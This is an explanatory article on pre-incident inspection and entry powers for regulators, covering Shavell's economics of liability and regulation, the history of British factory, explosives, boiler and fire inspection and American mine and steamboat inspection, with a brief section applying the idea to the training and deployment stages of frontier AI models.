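# Pre-incident inspection and entry powers for regulators of high-risk technologies

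## What inspection and entry powers are, and the case for using them before an accident

Inspection and entry powers are legal rights that let officials go into a site and examine it. Some officials hold these rights before anything has gone wrong, others only afterwards. Federal mine inspectors in the United States are in the first group, and may enter any mine in the country without a prior injury or a suspected violation. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* section forbids anyone to give advance notice of a safety inspection. It also requires inspectors to cover the whole of every underground mine at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. A mine that gives off more than a million cubic feet of methane in 24 hours gets a spot inspection at least once every five working days, at irregular intervals.

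The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates plane crashes and train derailments, has a much narrower right of entry. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section, its staff may enter property where a transportation accident has happened or where the wreckage lies, and once there they may do anything necessary to investigate. A hangar full of badly maintained aircraft that have not yet crashed falls outside that right. (Checking the hangar is a job for a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration.)

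The mine inspectors' power is pre-incident, meaning they can use it before any accident or serious harm has occurred. Such powers go back at least to the factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833.

### Entry, inspection and their neighbours

An entry power is a legal right to go into premises, with or without the occupier's consent. An inspection power is a legal right to examine premises, equipment, records or systems to see whether they are safe or lawful. Laws usually grant both together. British government guidance, *Powers of entry*, describes "associated powers" that set out what officials may do once inside, such as searching, seizing items or collecting samples. British ministers reviewed 1,237 entry powers in 2013 and 2014 and agreed to cut the total to 912.

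A power to enter premises may allow an inspector to do little once inside. Officers of HMRC, the British tax authority, may enter and inspect business premises, but HMRC's *Compliance Handbook* tells them never to force entry or conduct a search. Its rule of thumb is that "inspect is by eye and search is by hand", though the handbook calls this too simplistic, since officers may touch and open things as long as they are not looking for something hidden. The distinction makes sense in a shop or warehouse, but in a data centre it would let an inspector look at the machines without any right to find out what they were computing.

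Licensing and requests for information resemble inspection, but a regulator can use either without visiting the premises. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a regulator approves it. A licence gives officials a right to visit only if the law or the licence itself says so. A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers. HMRC distinguishes inspection from such requests even during a visit. Its officers may look at the records that the law obliges a business to keep, but for anything further they need the person's agreement or a formal demand. These demands are limited because the company assembles the answer and the regulator has to know what to ask for.

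A third-party auditor is a private body that checks a company's compliance, often for a fee from that company. Auditors normally gain access by contract, and a company that dislikes their questions can often hire a different auditor the next year. Finally, accident investigators may have very strong rights of entry and examination, but they can use them only after an accident.

### Six features of a power

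Two laws that both provide for "inspection" can differ widely in what triggers an inspection, what notice and authorisation it requires, what it covers, what the penalty is for refusing it, and whether the regulator can order changes.

The trigger is the condition that must be met before officials may use the power. It can be a scheduled date, a suspicion, a complaint or an accident, and one law may contain several. American mine inspectors visit on a schedule, and more often if a mine is gassy or an explosion there has killed or seriously injured someone in the past five years. They must also visit as soon as possible when a miners' representative reports reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation or an imminent danger. Under the U.S. Code, the copy of the report given to the mine's operator must leave out the representative's name.

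HMRC must normally give an occupier at least seven days' notice of an inspection, though its officers can arrive unannounced where that is essential. In Britain, health and safety officers make most of their visits without an appointment, according to Mid Suffolk District Council's *Inspection of Workplaces*. A ban on advance notice is hard to enforce at a large site with one gate. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Advance notification of federal mine inspectors still a serious problem* said that some operators were still tipping off their employees when inspectors arrived, after two years of tougher enforcement. A phone call underground gives a crew time to fix a fault just for the inspection.

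Authorisation concerns who must approve the visit. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the main British workplace safety law, the inspector's own judgment is enough. Inspectors who have reason to believe they need to enter premises may do so at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. Elsewhere, inspectors may need an administrative warrant, which is a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection. Judges grant these on a lower standard than criminal search warrants.

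Scope covers what officials may examine and what they may do to it. British workplace inspectors have far more latitude than tax officers. *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, guidance from HSE, the national workplace safety regulator, covers taking samples, running tests, obtaining documents from computers and ordering that an area be left undisturbed. Scope can also extend beyond the site. Since 2024 the transportation board has been able to require design data from manufacturers so that it can run its own simulations of an accident.

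How well a right of entry works against an unwilling owner depends on the penalty for refusal. Assurity Consulting (2022), a workplace safety consultancy, reported in a newsletter that a court in Kilmarnock, Scotland, fined a man £1,500 for refusing to let an inspector into premises where unsafe work was going on. A fine of that size might hurt a small builder, but a large company with something serious to hide would pay it without much thought.

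The last feature is what officials can do about a fault they find. An American mine inspector who believes that an operator has broken the rules issues a written citation with a deadline for fixing the problem. British officers can serve an improvement notice, which also sets a deadline, or a prohibition notice, which stops the activity. The transportation board can only make recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to them within 90 days but may refuse to follow them if the reply gives reasons.

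### Shavell's argument for acting before harm

In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the standard argument against simply letting firms run their plants as they see fit and making them pay for any damage.

He began with the case where making firms pay for harm afterwards works perfectly. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The social goal is to minimize *x + p(x)h*. A firm that must pay *h* after every accident has this same total as its expected cost, so it chooses the right amount of care without being inspected.

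In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the working paper behind one of the 1984 articles, Shavell named four considerations that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models the problems of payment and lawsuits. A firm with assets *y*, which victims sue with probability *q*, minimises the sum of its spending on care and its expected liability, *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. If *q* is below one, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the firm's expected liability is too low and it takes too little care. Economists call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Victims may not sue because the harm is hard to trace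 to its source, emerges only years later, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a suit worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that a firm's activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year. If the firm is worth $10 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year.

Suppose that a safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $250 million in expected harm each year, so society would benefit from it. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm it causes, the measure would cut the firm's expected liability by only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm owes nothing, it would save the firm at most the whole $100 million. Either way, the measure would cost the firm more than it saved, so the firm would not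 adopt it. If victims have only an even chance of suing successfully, the firm's expected liability without the measure falls to $50 million. If managers also believe that the yearly risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they will estimate that liability at $5 million, a hundredth of the true expected harm.

A rule that requires the safety measure avoids much of this, because the penalty for breaking it has to outweigh only the cost of the measure, not the cost of the catastrophe. If inspectors check every year, any fine above $200 million is enough. If they check at random with a 20% chance each year, the fine must exceed $1 billion. The firm can pay either amount. The managers' opinion of the risk also no longer matters much, provided the regulator's estimate is better than theirs.

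This argument supports safety rules, but inspection and entry powers need a further argument. In his 1983 model, Shavell assumes that firms obey the standard. In practice someone has to check, and the case for entry is strongest where documents and remote measurements cannot show whether a firm complies. Regulation is also not the only remedy for a firm that cannot pay. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, also lists minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and making a party with some control over the firm pay in its place. In the example above, though, a minimum asset requirement would have to be $50 billion to close the gap.

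### When the argument fails

The argument weakens when the regulator knows less than the firm. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from fairly safe ones has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and only the firm knows the figure. Liability alone did better than the best uniform standard when firms had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65%. Regulation did better only at $60,000 and 50%. In the two cases where liability did better, the best policy combined it with a somewhat lower standard, which set a minimum while liability pushed the riskier firms to exceed it.

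Shavell treats the regulator's ignorance as fixed, but inspection can reduce it, provided the inspectors understand what they are looking at. An official who has seen the plant may be able to set a standard that fits it. For an unfamiliar technology, this seems a better reason to inspect than checking compliance with a list of requirements, since nobody yet knows what the list should contain.

Checking before harm also costs more than checking after it. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines restaurants that could cut their long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1% by installing $2,000 sprinklers. If verifying that a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, a regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5. Shavell notes that a regulator's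 superior expertise does not by itself justify regulation, because experts could publish the standard and leave courts to enforce it. But if a restaurant has only $10,000 in assets, its expected liability without sprinklers is $400, so the threat of liability will not persuade it to spend $2,000 on them.

Other objections have less to do with economics. On privacy, the Home Office (2011), the British interior ministry, told departments seeking new powers that any access to a person's property or records interferes with individual rights and needs justification. An inspector who has seen how a product works may leak trade secrets. Inspection also costs the public money and takes up the time of firms' staff. Inspectors who rely on an industry for information, and perhaps for their next job, may come to share its view of what is safe, a problem known as capture. A clean report can give false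 assurance about hazards the inspector could not detect. And a government can misuse the power politically, by sending inspectors to harass a company it dislikes. These objections would matter less if inspection did nothing to prevent harm, because there would then be no reason to have it. Researchers have used field experiments to test whether inspection prevents harm.

### What "before an accident" means for AI

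An AI company creates a model in a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months and can use many thousands of specialised chips. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds a copy of them can run it. The company may then use the model for its own work, such as writing software or helping to develop the next model. This internal deployment can begin well before the public knows the model exists. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the company can change or switch off, or through publication of the weights, which is irreversible. The law could allow inspectors in at any of these stages. Inspectors who can enter only after release will be too late to prevent theft of the weights during testing, or damage the model does inside the company's systems before then. This matters most for frontier models, the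 most capable at a given time, because even their developers may not fully know their abilities when training ends.

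## British factories and explosives works, and steam boilers in Britain and America

Britain had laws on child labour in cotton mills for 31 years before it paid anyone to enforce them. The first, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, banned them from night work and made owners limewash the walls. Magistrates, the unpaid local gentlemen who tried minor offences, were supposed to appoint two visitors for their county every year. The visitors were not allowed to have any connection with a mill, and could enter one whenever they thought fit, without waiting for a complaint or an accident.

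Little came of this broad power because it was nobody's job to use it. According to *Origins of the Factory Acts* by Innes, a House of Lords committee learned in 1819 that magistrates in many counties had followed the Act at first, but that they appointed fewer visitors over time and the remaining visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still registered.

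Parliament then made entry harder. An Act of 1819 extended the twelve-hour limit to all children in cotton mills, but magistrates could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law. The most likely witnesses were the mill's own workers, who depended on the owner for their wages. By 1825, according to the MP John Cam Hobhouse, the Act had led to only two prosecutions.

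### The four inspectors of 1833

In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament blamed the failure of the earlier law partly on the lack of officers with a special duty to enforce it. The Act let the Crown appoint four inspectors for textile mills across the United Kingdom. The rules they enforced concerned hours and schooling more than safety. Mills other than silk mills could no longer employ children under nine. Children under 13 could work at most 48 hours a week, a limit phased in over two and a half years, and nobody under 18 could work at night.

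Inspectors could enter any mill by day or night while it was working, bring anyone they chose, examine anyone they found there, and take evidence on oath. The mill's registers had to be open to them at all times, and they could order an owner to send any information they thought necessary about the workers or the work. The entry power did not require them to give notice or obtain a warrant.

The inspectors also made law and judged cases. The same inspector could issue regulations that bound every mill owner and enter a mill to check compliance. He could then sit as a magistrate, convict the owner of breaking the regulations and set a fine of between £1 and £20. He could also imprison witnesses for up to two months if they refused to appear. A convicted person could appeal only in forgery cases.

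Anyone who wilfully obstructed an inspector faced a fine of up to £10, half the maximum for an ordinary offence under the Act, so an owner with several offences to hide might be fined less by keeping the inspector out. The inspector's main recourse against obstruction was his power to give orders to local constables.

The number of mills was a bigger problem. The country had about 4,000, and an inspector who visited a different one every working day would have needed more than three years to cover his share.

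### Assistants who could not see the machines

The Home Secretary could appoint superintendents to help the inspectors, but under the 1833 Act superintendents could enter only a mill's schoolroom, counting-house (office) and other parts where no manufacturing took place. They could read the register of children but could not check it against the children at work on the mill floor.

A report by Leonard Horner, a geologist and the best known of the early inspectors, shows why that mattered. In a passage reproduced by The Peel Web, a history website, he describes visiting a mill near Bury and noticing a girl who looked very young for the age on her certificate, thirteen. She had been working twelve hours a day for more than two years. Her father, who employed her as his assistant, admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. A superintendent who stayed in the counting-house would have had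 no reason to doubt her certificate.

Some superintendents were also dishonest. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) describes one who appeared to be pocketing fines and another, Daniel Webster, who lost his post for taking money from mill owners. The 1833 Act had added to the temptation by letting courts give half of any fine to whoever brought the complaint. In 1837 Horner ordered his superintendents never to accept a share. The inspectors themselves had to pay for travel and lodging out of their £1,000 salaries, and early on they routinely stayed and dined with the mill owners they were supposed to inspect.

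The *Factories Act 1844*, which Horner drafted, turned superintendents into sub-inspectors and gave them the same right of entry as inspectors. Both ranks could now enter every part of a factory whenever anyone was employed there. By day, they could also enter any place they had reason to believe was a factory, so an owner could not keep them out by denying that it was one. They could question people in private, including anyone who had worked there in the previous two months.

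The Act also defined the offence of obstruction, which included hiding a child from an inspector or knowingly delaying the inspector's entry. Delay mattered because children could leave a mill by the back door within minutes. Anyone opening a factory had to notify the inspectors' office in London within a month, which gave inspectors their first legal means of learning which sites existed.

In return, the inspectors lost their powers to act as magistrates and to make general regulations. This was fairer to mill owners, but it also meant that every prosecution had to go before local magistrates, some of whom owned mills. The 1844 Act also brought the inspectors into safety work by requiring owners to fence dangerous machinery that women and children worked near.

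### Prosecutions and compliance

Horner had already seen local magistrates treat a mill owner leniently. In June 1837 he prosecuted Ashworth's of Bolton, a firm with a good reputation whose director he knew socially, for several breaches, including employing children without certificates of age. According to Cawood, the owners sat in court alongside the four magistrates. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others and imposed the minimum fine of £3 in all, plus £2 11s in costs. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, using a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing a child under thirteen. The magistrates agreed that the offence had taken place but acquitted the firm because it had not been wilful or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father £1.

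Fines were so low, and the chance of being caught so small, that it was cheaper for a firm to pay the occasional fine than to obey the law. Horner complained in 1838 that news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly through a neighbourhood, giving offenders time to hide the evidence. In 1849 he reported that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. Fines were often small even much later. A list of cases from 1862 in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* includes a Glamorgan employer who kept three young people at work after six in the evening. She paid a £1 fine and £1 in costs, and the inspectors then dropped two of the cases against her.

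Historians disagree about how typical Horner's experience was. In 1984 A. E. Peacock described the prosecution of the early Factory Acts as "successful" in the title of an article. Bartrip (1985) replied in *Success or failure?*, and Nardinelli (1985) in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. Peacock (1985) then asked, in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, whether the two sides shared a hidden consensus. Godfrey notes in *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* that such studies have not settled whether the magistrates were partial.

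A conviction rate is a poor measure of compliance. By 1894 magistrates were dismissing only 75 of 3,220 cases under the Factory Acts, or about 2%, according to figures in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. That could mean that magistrates had become fairer, or that inspectors had learned to bring only cases they were sure to win. The rate also leaves out the mills that inspectors never visited. Court records also omit much of the work of an inspector like James Stuart, Horner's successor in Scotland, who preferred to remonstrate with owners in private. Some of those owners may have changed their ways, and others may have learned that nothing would happen to them. To find out, someone would have had to inspect mills at random and compare them with mills left alone, as modern researchers have done.

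The changes in the inspectorate are better documented. Cawood credits the inspectors with winning travel expenses and pensions for their staff, which reduced the temptation to take bribes, and with moving towards appointment on merit. In 1855 an association of factory owners petitioned the Home Secretary to remove Horner. The Home Secretary reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners but kept him in office. This mattered because a right of entry would have been of little use to an inspector whom the industry could get dismissed.

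### The Explosives Act 1875

Other inspectorates followed the factory model. Cawood counts ten in the fifty years after 1832, including those for prisons, mines and salmon fisheries. An inspectorate for gunpowder came in 1871, after two disasters. In December 1870 an explosion at a cartridge factory in Witton, near Birmingham, killed more than 50 people. The following August the guncotton works at Stowmarket in Suffolk blew up and killed more than 20. The government appointed Vivian Majendie, an artillery officer, to inspect such works, and he found the existing law badly out of date. Then, in October 1874, a barge carrying gunpowder exploded on the Regent's Canal in London, killing its crew and destroying a bridge. Parliament passed the Explosives Act the next June.

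The Act combined licensing with inspection. To open a factory, a manufacturer had to send plans to the Home Secretary and then get the local authority's consent to the site. The licence fixed the distance between buildings, what each building could contain and how many people could work in it at once. A small dealer whose shop held up to 200 pounds of gunpowder needed only to register.

Government inspectors could enter any licensed factory or magazine at any hour, examine every part of it and take samples, as long as they did not unnecessarily obstruct the work. They could enter registered shops at reasonable times by day. An occupier who refused entry faced a fine of up to £100, ten times the 1833 figure. Officers needed more authority to enter unlicensed premises where someone might be making explosives in secret. They had to have a magistrate's warrant or, if waiting for one might cost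 lives, a written order from a senior police officer or inspector.

Inspectors could also order an occupier to change a practice they found unnecessarily dangerous, even if no rule covered it. An occupier who objected could go to arbitration. This power suited an industry in which chemists kept inventing new explosives, because it let the government regulate hazards that Parliament had not foreseen. Factory inspectors had no comparable general power in 1875.

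Far fewer people died making explosives after the Act. Explosions at Witton and Stowmarket had killed about 80 people within nine months, whereas for the rest of the century licensed factories usually had around ten deaths a year or fewer, even though the industry was growing. This comparison somewhat overstates the Act's effect, since Parliament legislated just after an unusually bad run and some improvement was likely anyway. Large new firms were also building isolated works with small, scattered huts, partly for their own protection. Because licensing and inspection began together, it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed. Rules on the spacing of huts and the number of people in each would save lives even without inspection, though a foreman in a hurry could easily put six people in a hut meant for four.

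Annual averages are also a poor guide when rare disasters cause most of the deaths. In 1916 an explosion at a munitions works near Faversham in Kent killed more than 100 people, more than peacetime accidents typically killed in a decade.

### Steamboat boilers in the United States

A steam boiler can burst if its plates corrode, its water runs low or its crew ties down the safety valve to gain speed, and the explosion can scald or crush everyone nearby. On American river steamboats in the early nineteenth century, hundreds of passengers might be sitting above the boiler. A federal count published in 1848 listed 233 steamboat explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths.

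Congress first acted in July 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed well over 100 people. The new law required boiler inspections every six months and hull inspections every year. An owner who ran a boat without a certificate faced a $500 fine. If a boiler burst, a court would presume negligence until the owner proved otherwise.

The inspections were weak. A federal judge appointed the inspector at the request of the boat's owner, who paid the inspector $5 for each examination. The law set no required strength for boilers, prescribed no test and did not require engineers to be qualified. An inspector who failed too many boats could expect fewer requests. In effect, this was a third-party audit with a judge's formal approval. Explosions continued through the 1840s.

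The Steamboat Act of 1852 addressed most of these faults. It created nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed, and put local inspectors on salaries. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water at one and a half times the permitted steam pressure, so that a weak boiler would leak instead of exploding. They also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences. A boat could not lawfully carry passengers without a certificate, so owners needed the inspection and inspectors did not have to force their way aboard.

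On the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened, deaths fell from more than a thousand in the five years up to 1852 to a few hundred in the five years after the new system began. The contrast with 1838 suggests that the design of the inspection system mattered, since the same industry under the same government improved only when inspectors had independent pay, a fixed test and control over licences. But the new system may not explain the whole fall, because railways were taking passengers off the rivers in the 1850s, boiler plate was improving, and the years just before the Act had been exceptionally deadly.

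Annual inspections also could not prevent operators from overloading a boat or making risky repairs between visits. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Inspectors had certified the boat that same month for fewer than 400 people, but it was carrying about 2,000, and a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler a few days before the explosion.

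### Britain leaves boilers to the insurers

British engineers knew about boiler inspection, but for decades Parliament chose not to require it. Bartrip's *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* examines the question in the context of historians' long debate over whether Victorian government grew out of ideology or circumstance. Boilers don't fit either explanation easily, because explosions were frequent but the state mostly did not intervene.

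In 1854 a group of Manchester engineers and manufacturers founded a private association, later the Manchester Steam Users' Association, to inspect its members' boilers. Commercial insurers soon offered inspection along with compensation if a boiler burst, which gave them good reason to be strict. But these schemes were voluntary, and the owners of worn-out second-hand boilers were the least likely to join.

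A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871 and rejected it, mainly because owners might feel less responsible once an official had approved their boilers. As a compromise, the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report an explosion within 24 hours to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. The Board could then send engineers to enter the site, find the cause and publish it, and owners could be made to pay the costs of a formal investigation. The Act exempted domestic boilers. Like American transportation investigators today, the engineers had no right to enter before an accident.

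Even so, deaths fell. In the 1860s, contemporaries estimated about 50 explosions and 75 deaths a year. After 1882 the Board of Trade recorded roughly 30 deaths a year, although it counted more explosions than before because owners now had to report small ones. This is evidence that a technology can become safer without a state right of entry before accidents. Every boiler owner could learn from the published findings what had gone wrong elsewhere, and some may have turned to an insurer to avoid having to pay for an inquiry. Steel was also replacing iron, and owners were scrapping old boilers. Nobody can say how much of the decline each of these caused, or how many of the remaining deaths compulsory inspection would have prevented.

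The Factory and Workshop Act of 1901 finally required a competent person to examine every steam boiler in a factory or workshop at least once every 14 months. The owner had to keep the report in the factory's register, and factory inspectors could enter at any time to check that it existed. The examiner was usually an insurer's engineer, whom the owner chose and paid. The state therefore needed few boiler experts of its own, but it depended on the insurers' judgment. Deaths had been falling slowly before 1901 and continued to do so, so the later figures are weak evidence of what the compulsory examinations added.

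### Section 20 of the 1974 Act

By the middle of the twentieth century, Britain had separate inspectorates and entry powers for factories, mines, explosives and several other trades. The later Factories Acts gave inspectors a power close to that of 1844, allowing them to enter a factory by day or night when they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was employed there. Many schools, hospitals and laboratories fell outside all of these laws. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, recommended a single framework, and Parliament enacted it two years later.

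Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets inspectors enter premises to enforce safety law, whatever the type of building. Inspectors could therefore visit the first wind farms and data centres without an amendment to the law, whereas the 1833 Act had to name the cotton, wool, flax and silk industries. An HSE booklet (2022) calls these inspectors' "warranted powers". The warrant is the document that appoints an inspector, not a judge's permission for a visit.

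Several of the details come from the Victorian Acts. As in 1844, the inspector may take a constable if he expects serious obstruction, and may require people to answer questions and sign a declaration that their answers are true. He may decide who else is in the room, although the person answering may now nominate someone to be present. Other powers go well beyond Horner's. An inspector can bring specialists and equipment, have a suspect machine dismantled, and take it away to preserve it as evidence. He can demand any document he needs for an investigation, whereas his predecessors could examine only the registers and papers that the law required a mill to keep. People on the site must give him whatever help he needs with things under their control. This may be the most useful power at a complicated plant, where an outsider may not know how to start a machine or find the right file.

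The same section protects the people and firms that inspectors examine. Prosecutors cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it or that person's spouse, which makes it safer for an employee to describe a dangerous practice he took part in. Before testing something that might be hazardous, an inspector must consult suitable people about the risks, and a manager on the site can normally insist on being present. The section does not compel anyone to hand over a lawyer's confidential advice. Since 2020 it has also stated that inspectors cannot use it to obtain communications data, such as records of who called whom, from a telephone or postal company without the company's consent.

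## British fire law: how brigades gained the right to inspect before a fire

From 1833, Britain's factory inspectors could enter a mill without waiting for an accident. Fire brigades began to gain a comparable power only in the mid-twentieth century, one type of building at a time.

The *Fire Services Act 1947* made counties and the larger towns responsible for brigades and gave them two duties to carry out before a fire. They had to obtain, "by inspection or otherwise", the information needed to fight a fire, such as the character of the buildings, the water supply and the ways in. They also had to advise on preventing fires and escaping from them, but only "when requested".

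The Act gave brigades a right of entry only for gathering information. An officer with written authority could enter at reasonable hours, on the same terms as a council's public health officer. He had to give 24 hours' notice unless the place was a factory or other workplace, and he needed a magistrate's warrant to use force if the occupier refused. He could insist on seeing where a warehouse's staircases were, but he had no right to enter to check whether people could escape down them, and he could not order anyone to move crates he found blocking one.

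### Keighley and the factories

In February 1956 a plumber's mate was fixing pipes to a ceiling at Eastwood Mills, a spinning mill in Keighley, Yorkshire, when his blow-lamp set fire to fluff on the joists. Six women and two men died, according to the inquest report in History of OSH's *Mill fire started by blow-lamp*.

An inspector could have found most of the faults that killed them. The mill had no fire alarm, its fire escape did not reach every floor, and someone had fastened the door at the foot of the stairs. A factory inspector had noticed the worst fault, the missing alarm, in 1951 and written to the firm. Inspectors then made five more visits without pursuing it, as a junior labour minister, Robert Carr, admitted in a debate recorded in Hansard (1956). The mill nevertheless held a certificate for its means of escape. A court fined the owners £15, according to *Eastwood Mills fire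 Keighley*, a history page by the firefighters' union, the FBU.

The factory inspectors at Keighley therefore had all the entry power they needed, but they had no system for checking that a firm had done as they asked. There were also few inspectors. An MP calculated in Hansard's *Factories Acts administration* that about 314 were available for some 340,000 workplaces, or more than 1,000 each. Carr estimated that 50% to 70% of the factories that were supposed to have a fire alarm did not have one.

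The brigades' fire prevention officers knew most about fire, but they could not enter factories to look for such faults without an invitation. Carr said that factory inspectors had therefore been encouraging owners to invite them. In October an MP pointed out that an employer could choose not to invite them. Carr replied that the government would get what it wanted "by persuasion and without any more powers" (Hansard, 1956).

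Less than three years later, ministers were taking more powers through Parliament, in what became the Factories Act of 1959. The Act moved the job of certifying escape routes from district councils to the fire authorities, the councils that ran the brigades. Parliament had given district councils the job in 1937, when they also ran the brigades. The 1947 Act moved the brigades but, by an accident of lawmaking, not the job of certifying, so public health inspectors trained for different work ended up judging fire escapes. The government had intended to keep this arrangement and changed its mind only after MPs argued against it in committee, as the later debate in Hansard (1959) shows.

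Under the *Factories Act, 1961*, which brought the factory laws together, a fire authority's officer checking the means of escape had the same right of entry as a factory inspector. To inspect other fire hazards, such as stored chemicals, a brigade officer needed written authority from a factory inspector and could only report to that inspector.

The MP Reader Harris had told the Commons that this would be awkward. He described a paint-spraying shop where a hollow breeze-block partition had filled with cellulose, so that a fire would have swept through the factory in seconds. The fire officer who saw it could not order the owner to remove the partition and had to telephone the factory inspector, under what Harris called the "Old Pals Act". In the same debate (Hansard, 1959), another MP asked for spot checks because word of a visit always got round. The minister answered that nobody would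 really complain if rumour of an inspection led a factory to perfect its fire precautions. This is a fair point about alarms, which stay in place once a firm has bought them, but a foreman can unlock a fire door for a visit and lock it again afterwards.

As in 1833, the maximum fine for obstructing an inspector was lower than the maximum for a serious offence. It was £20, compared with £300 for a breach likely to cause death. Officers who leaked a trade secret faced up to three months in prison.

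### Henderson's and the shops

On 22 June 1960 a fire at Henderson's, a department store in Liverpool, killed 11 people. The FBU's *William Henderson dept store fire* attributes the fire to arcing on an electricity cable and says it destroyed the store in just over an hour. An inspector on a routine visit would probably have missed a cable fault, but he would have had a better chance of seeing why a fire might spread so fast, since that usually depends on visible things such as open stairwells and undivided floors. But nobody from the brigade had a right to enter and assess them. Two weeks later the Liverpool MP Bessie Braddock told Parliament that the existing law on fire in shops consisted of the Public Health Act 1936 and, in Liverpool, a local Act of 1921 (Hansard 1960).

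The government had known about this gap for more than a decade. In 1949 a committee under Sir Ernest Gowers recommended health and safety rules for shops and offices. The next year, after three women died in a fire in Bradford, the Home Secretary said in Hansard (1950) that he was considering the committee's recommendations on escape from shops. They were still under consideration nine years later, when a backbencher introduced a bill on part of the subject, debated in Hansard's *Offices Bill* (1959). The bill became law in 1960, but it did not cover shops and left all the details to later regulations.

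The fire at Henderson's therefore did not create the policy, though it may have sped it up slightly. The government postponed its bill for a session because Parliament was too busy, as the Minister of Labour explained in Hansard (1962), and the Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act did not pass until 1963. Departmental rivalry may also have contributed to the delay. In Hansard (1961), an MP urged the minister not to let "empires" in Whitehall keep trained fire officers out of shops.

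The new Act covered more than eight million workers in over a million premises, according to Hansard (1963). It extended the factory fire rules to these premises. Larger shops and offices now needed a certificate from the fire authority, whose officers could enter to inspect. Many different authorities enforced other parts of the Act. Swann (1967), in the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of*, lists local authorities, inspectors of factories and of mines, and the overseers of two of London's societies of barristers.

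The minister had refused to include theatres. He said ordinary standards might force some of them to close, and that including them would make it hard to leave out cinemas, bingo and boxing. Parliament dealt with nightclubs separately, adding fire safeguards to the licensing laws after a fire at the Top Storey Club in Bolton killed 19 people in May 1961, some of whom had jumped from upper windows.

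None of this helped when a building had a good escape route that was locked or blocked. In November 1968 a fire in an upholstery factory in James Watt Street, Glasgow, killed 22 people, who could not get out through the barred windows or the locked fire exit. Afterwards *Fire Service Circular 21 1969* conceded that "human fallibility" could put "perfectly good" and authorised escape routes out of action. Inspectors can deal with locked doors only if they visit often and without warning.

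### Saffron Walden and the fire certificate

On Boxing Day 1969 a fire at the Rose and Crown hotel in Saffron Walden, Essex, killed 11 people. Seventeen months later Parliament passed the Fire Precautions Act 1971, which covered hotels. The government had started work on the legislation long before the fire. A minister said in Hansard's *Fire Precautions Bill* (1970) that a committee of officials, set up in 1962, had found the law on hotels and places of entertainment inadequate, and that drafting began in 1964. The bill then waited for an inquiry into the fire service as a whole.

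Hotel guests sleep upstairs in a building they do not know. An inspector can check whether they would hear a warning and whether smoke would fill the stairs before they got down. In 1969 the law covered only some hotels and boarding houses, and even in those, authorities could not require a means of warning people.

The main instrument of the 1971 Act was the fire certificate. The owner of a designated type of building had to apply for one, and the fire authority had to inspect the building before granting it. The certificate set out the escape routes, alarms and firefighting equipment, usually with a plan, and could limit the number of people inside. The owner had to tell the authority before making significant alterations, and could appeal to a court against its demands. This guaranteed every certified building at least one visit from an expert and gave owners a strong reason to let the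 expert in, much as the American steamboat law of 1852 had. But existing businesses could stay open while their applications were pending, and a certificate described a building as it was on the day of the visit, with no guarantee of a second visit.

The Act was also meant to stop Parliament from legislating after each disaster. The minister told MPs that "all too often" it had taken a major catastrophe to expose a weakness in the law. The Act let the government designate a new type of building by order, without a new Act. He mentioned dance halls in particular, because a fire at one in Saint-Laurent-du-Pont in France had killed more than 140 people a few weeks before.

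Ministers only ever designated hotels and boarding houses, in 1972, and factories, offices, shops and railway premises, in 1976. Dance halls and other places of entertainment stayed under local licensing. The bill let fire authorities require a certificate for an individual tall block of flats after consulting the housing authority, but such certificates never became routine.

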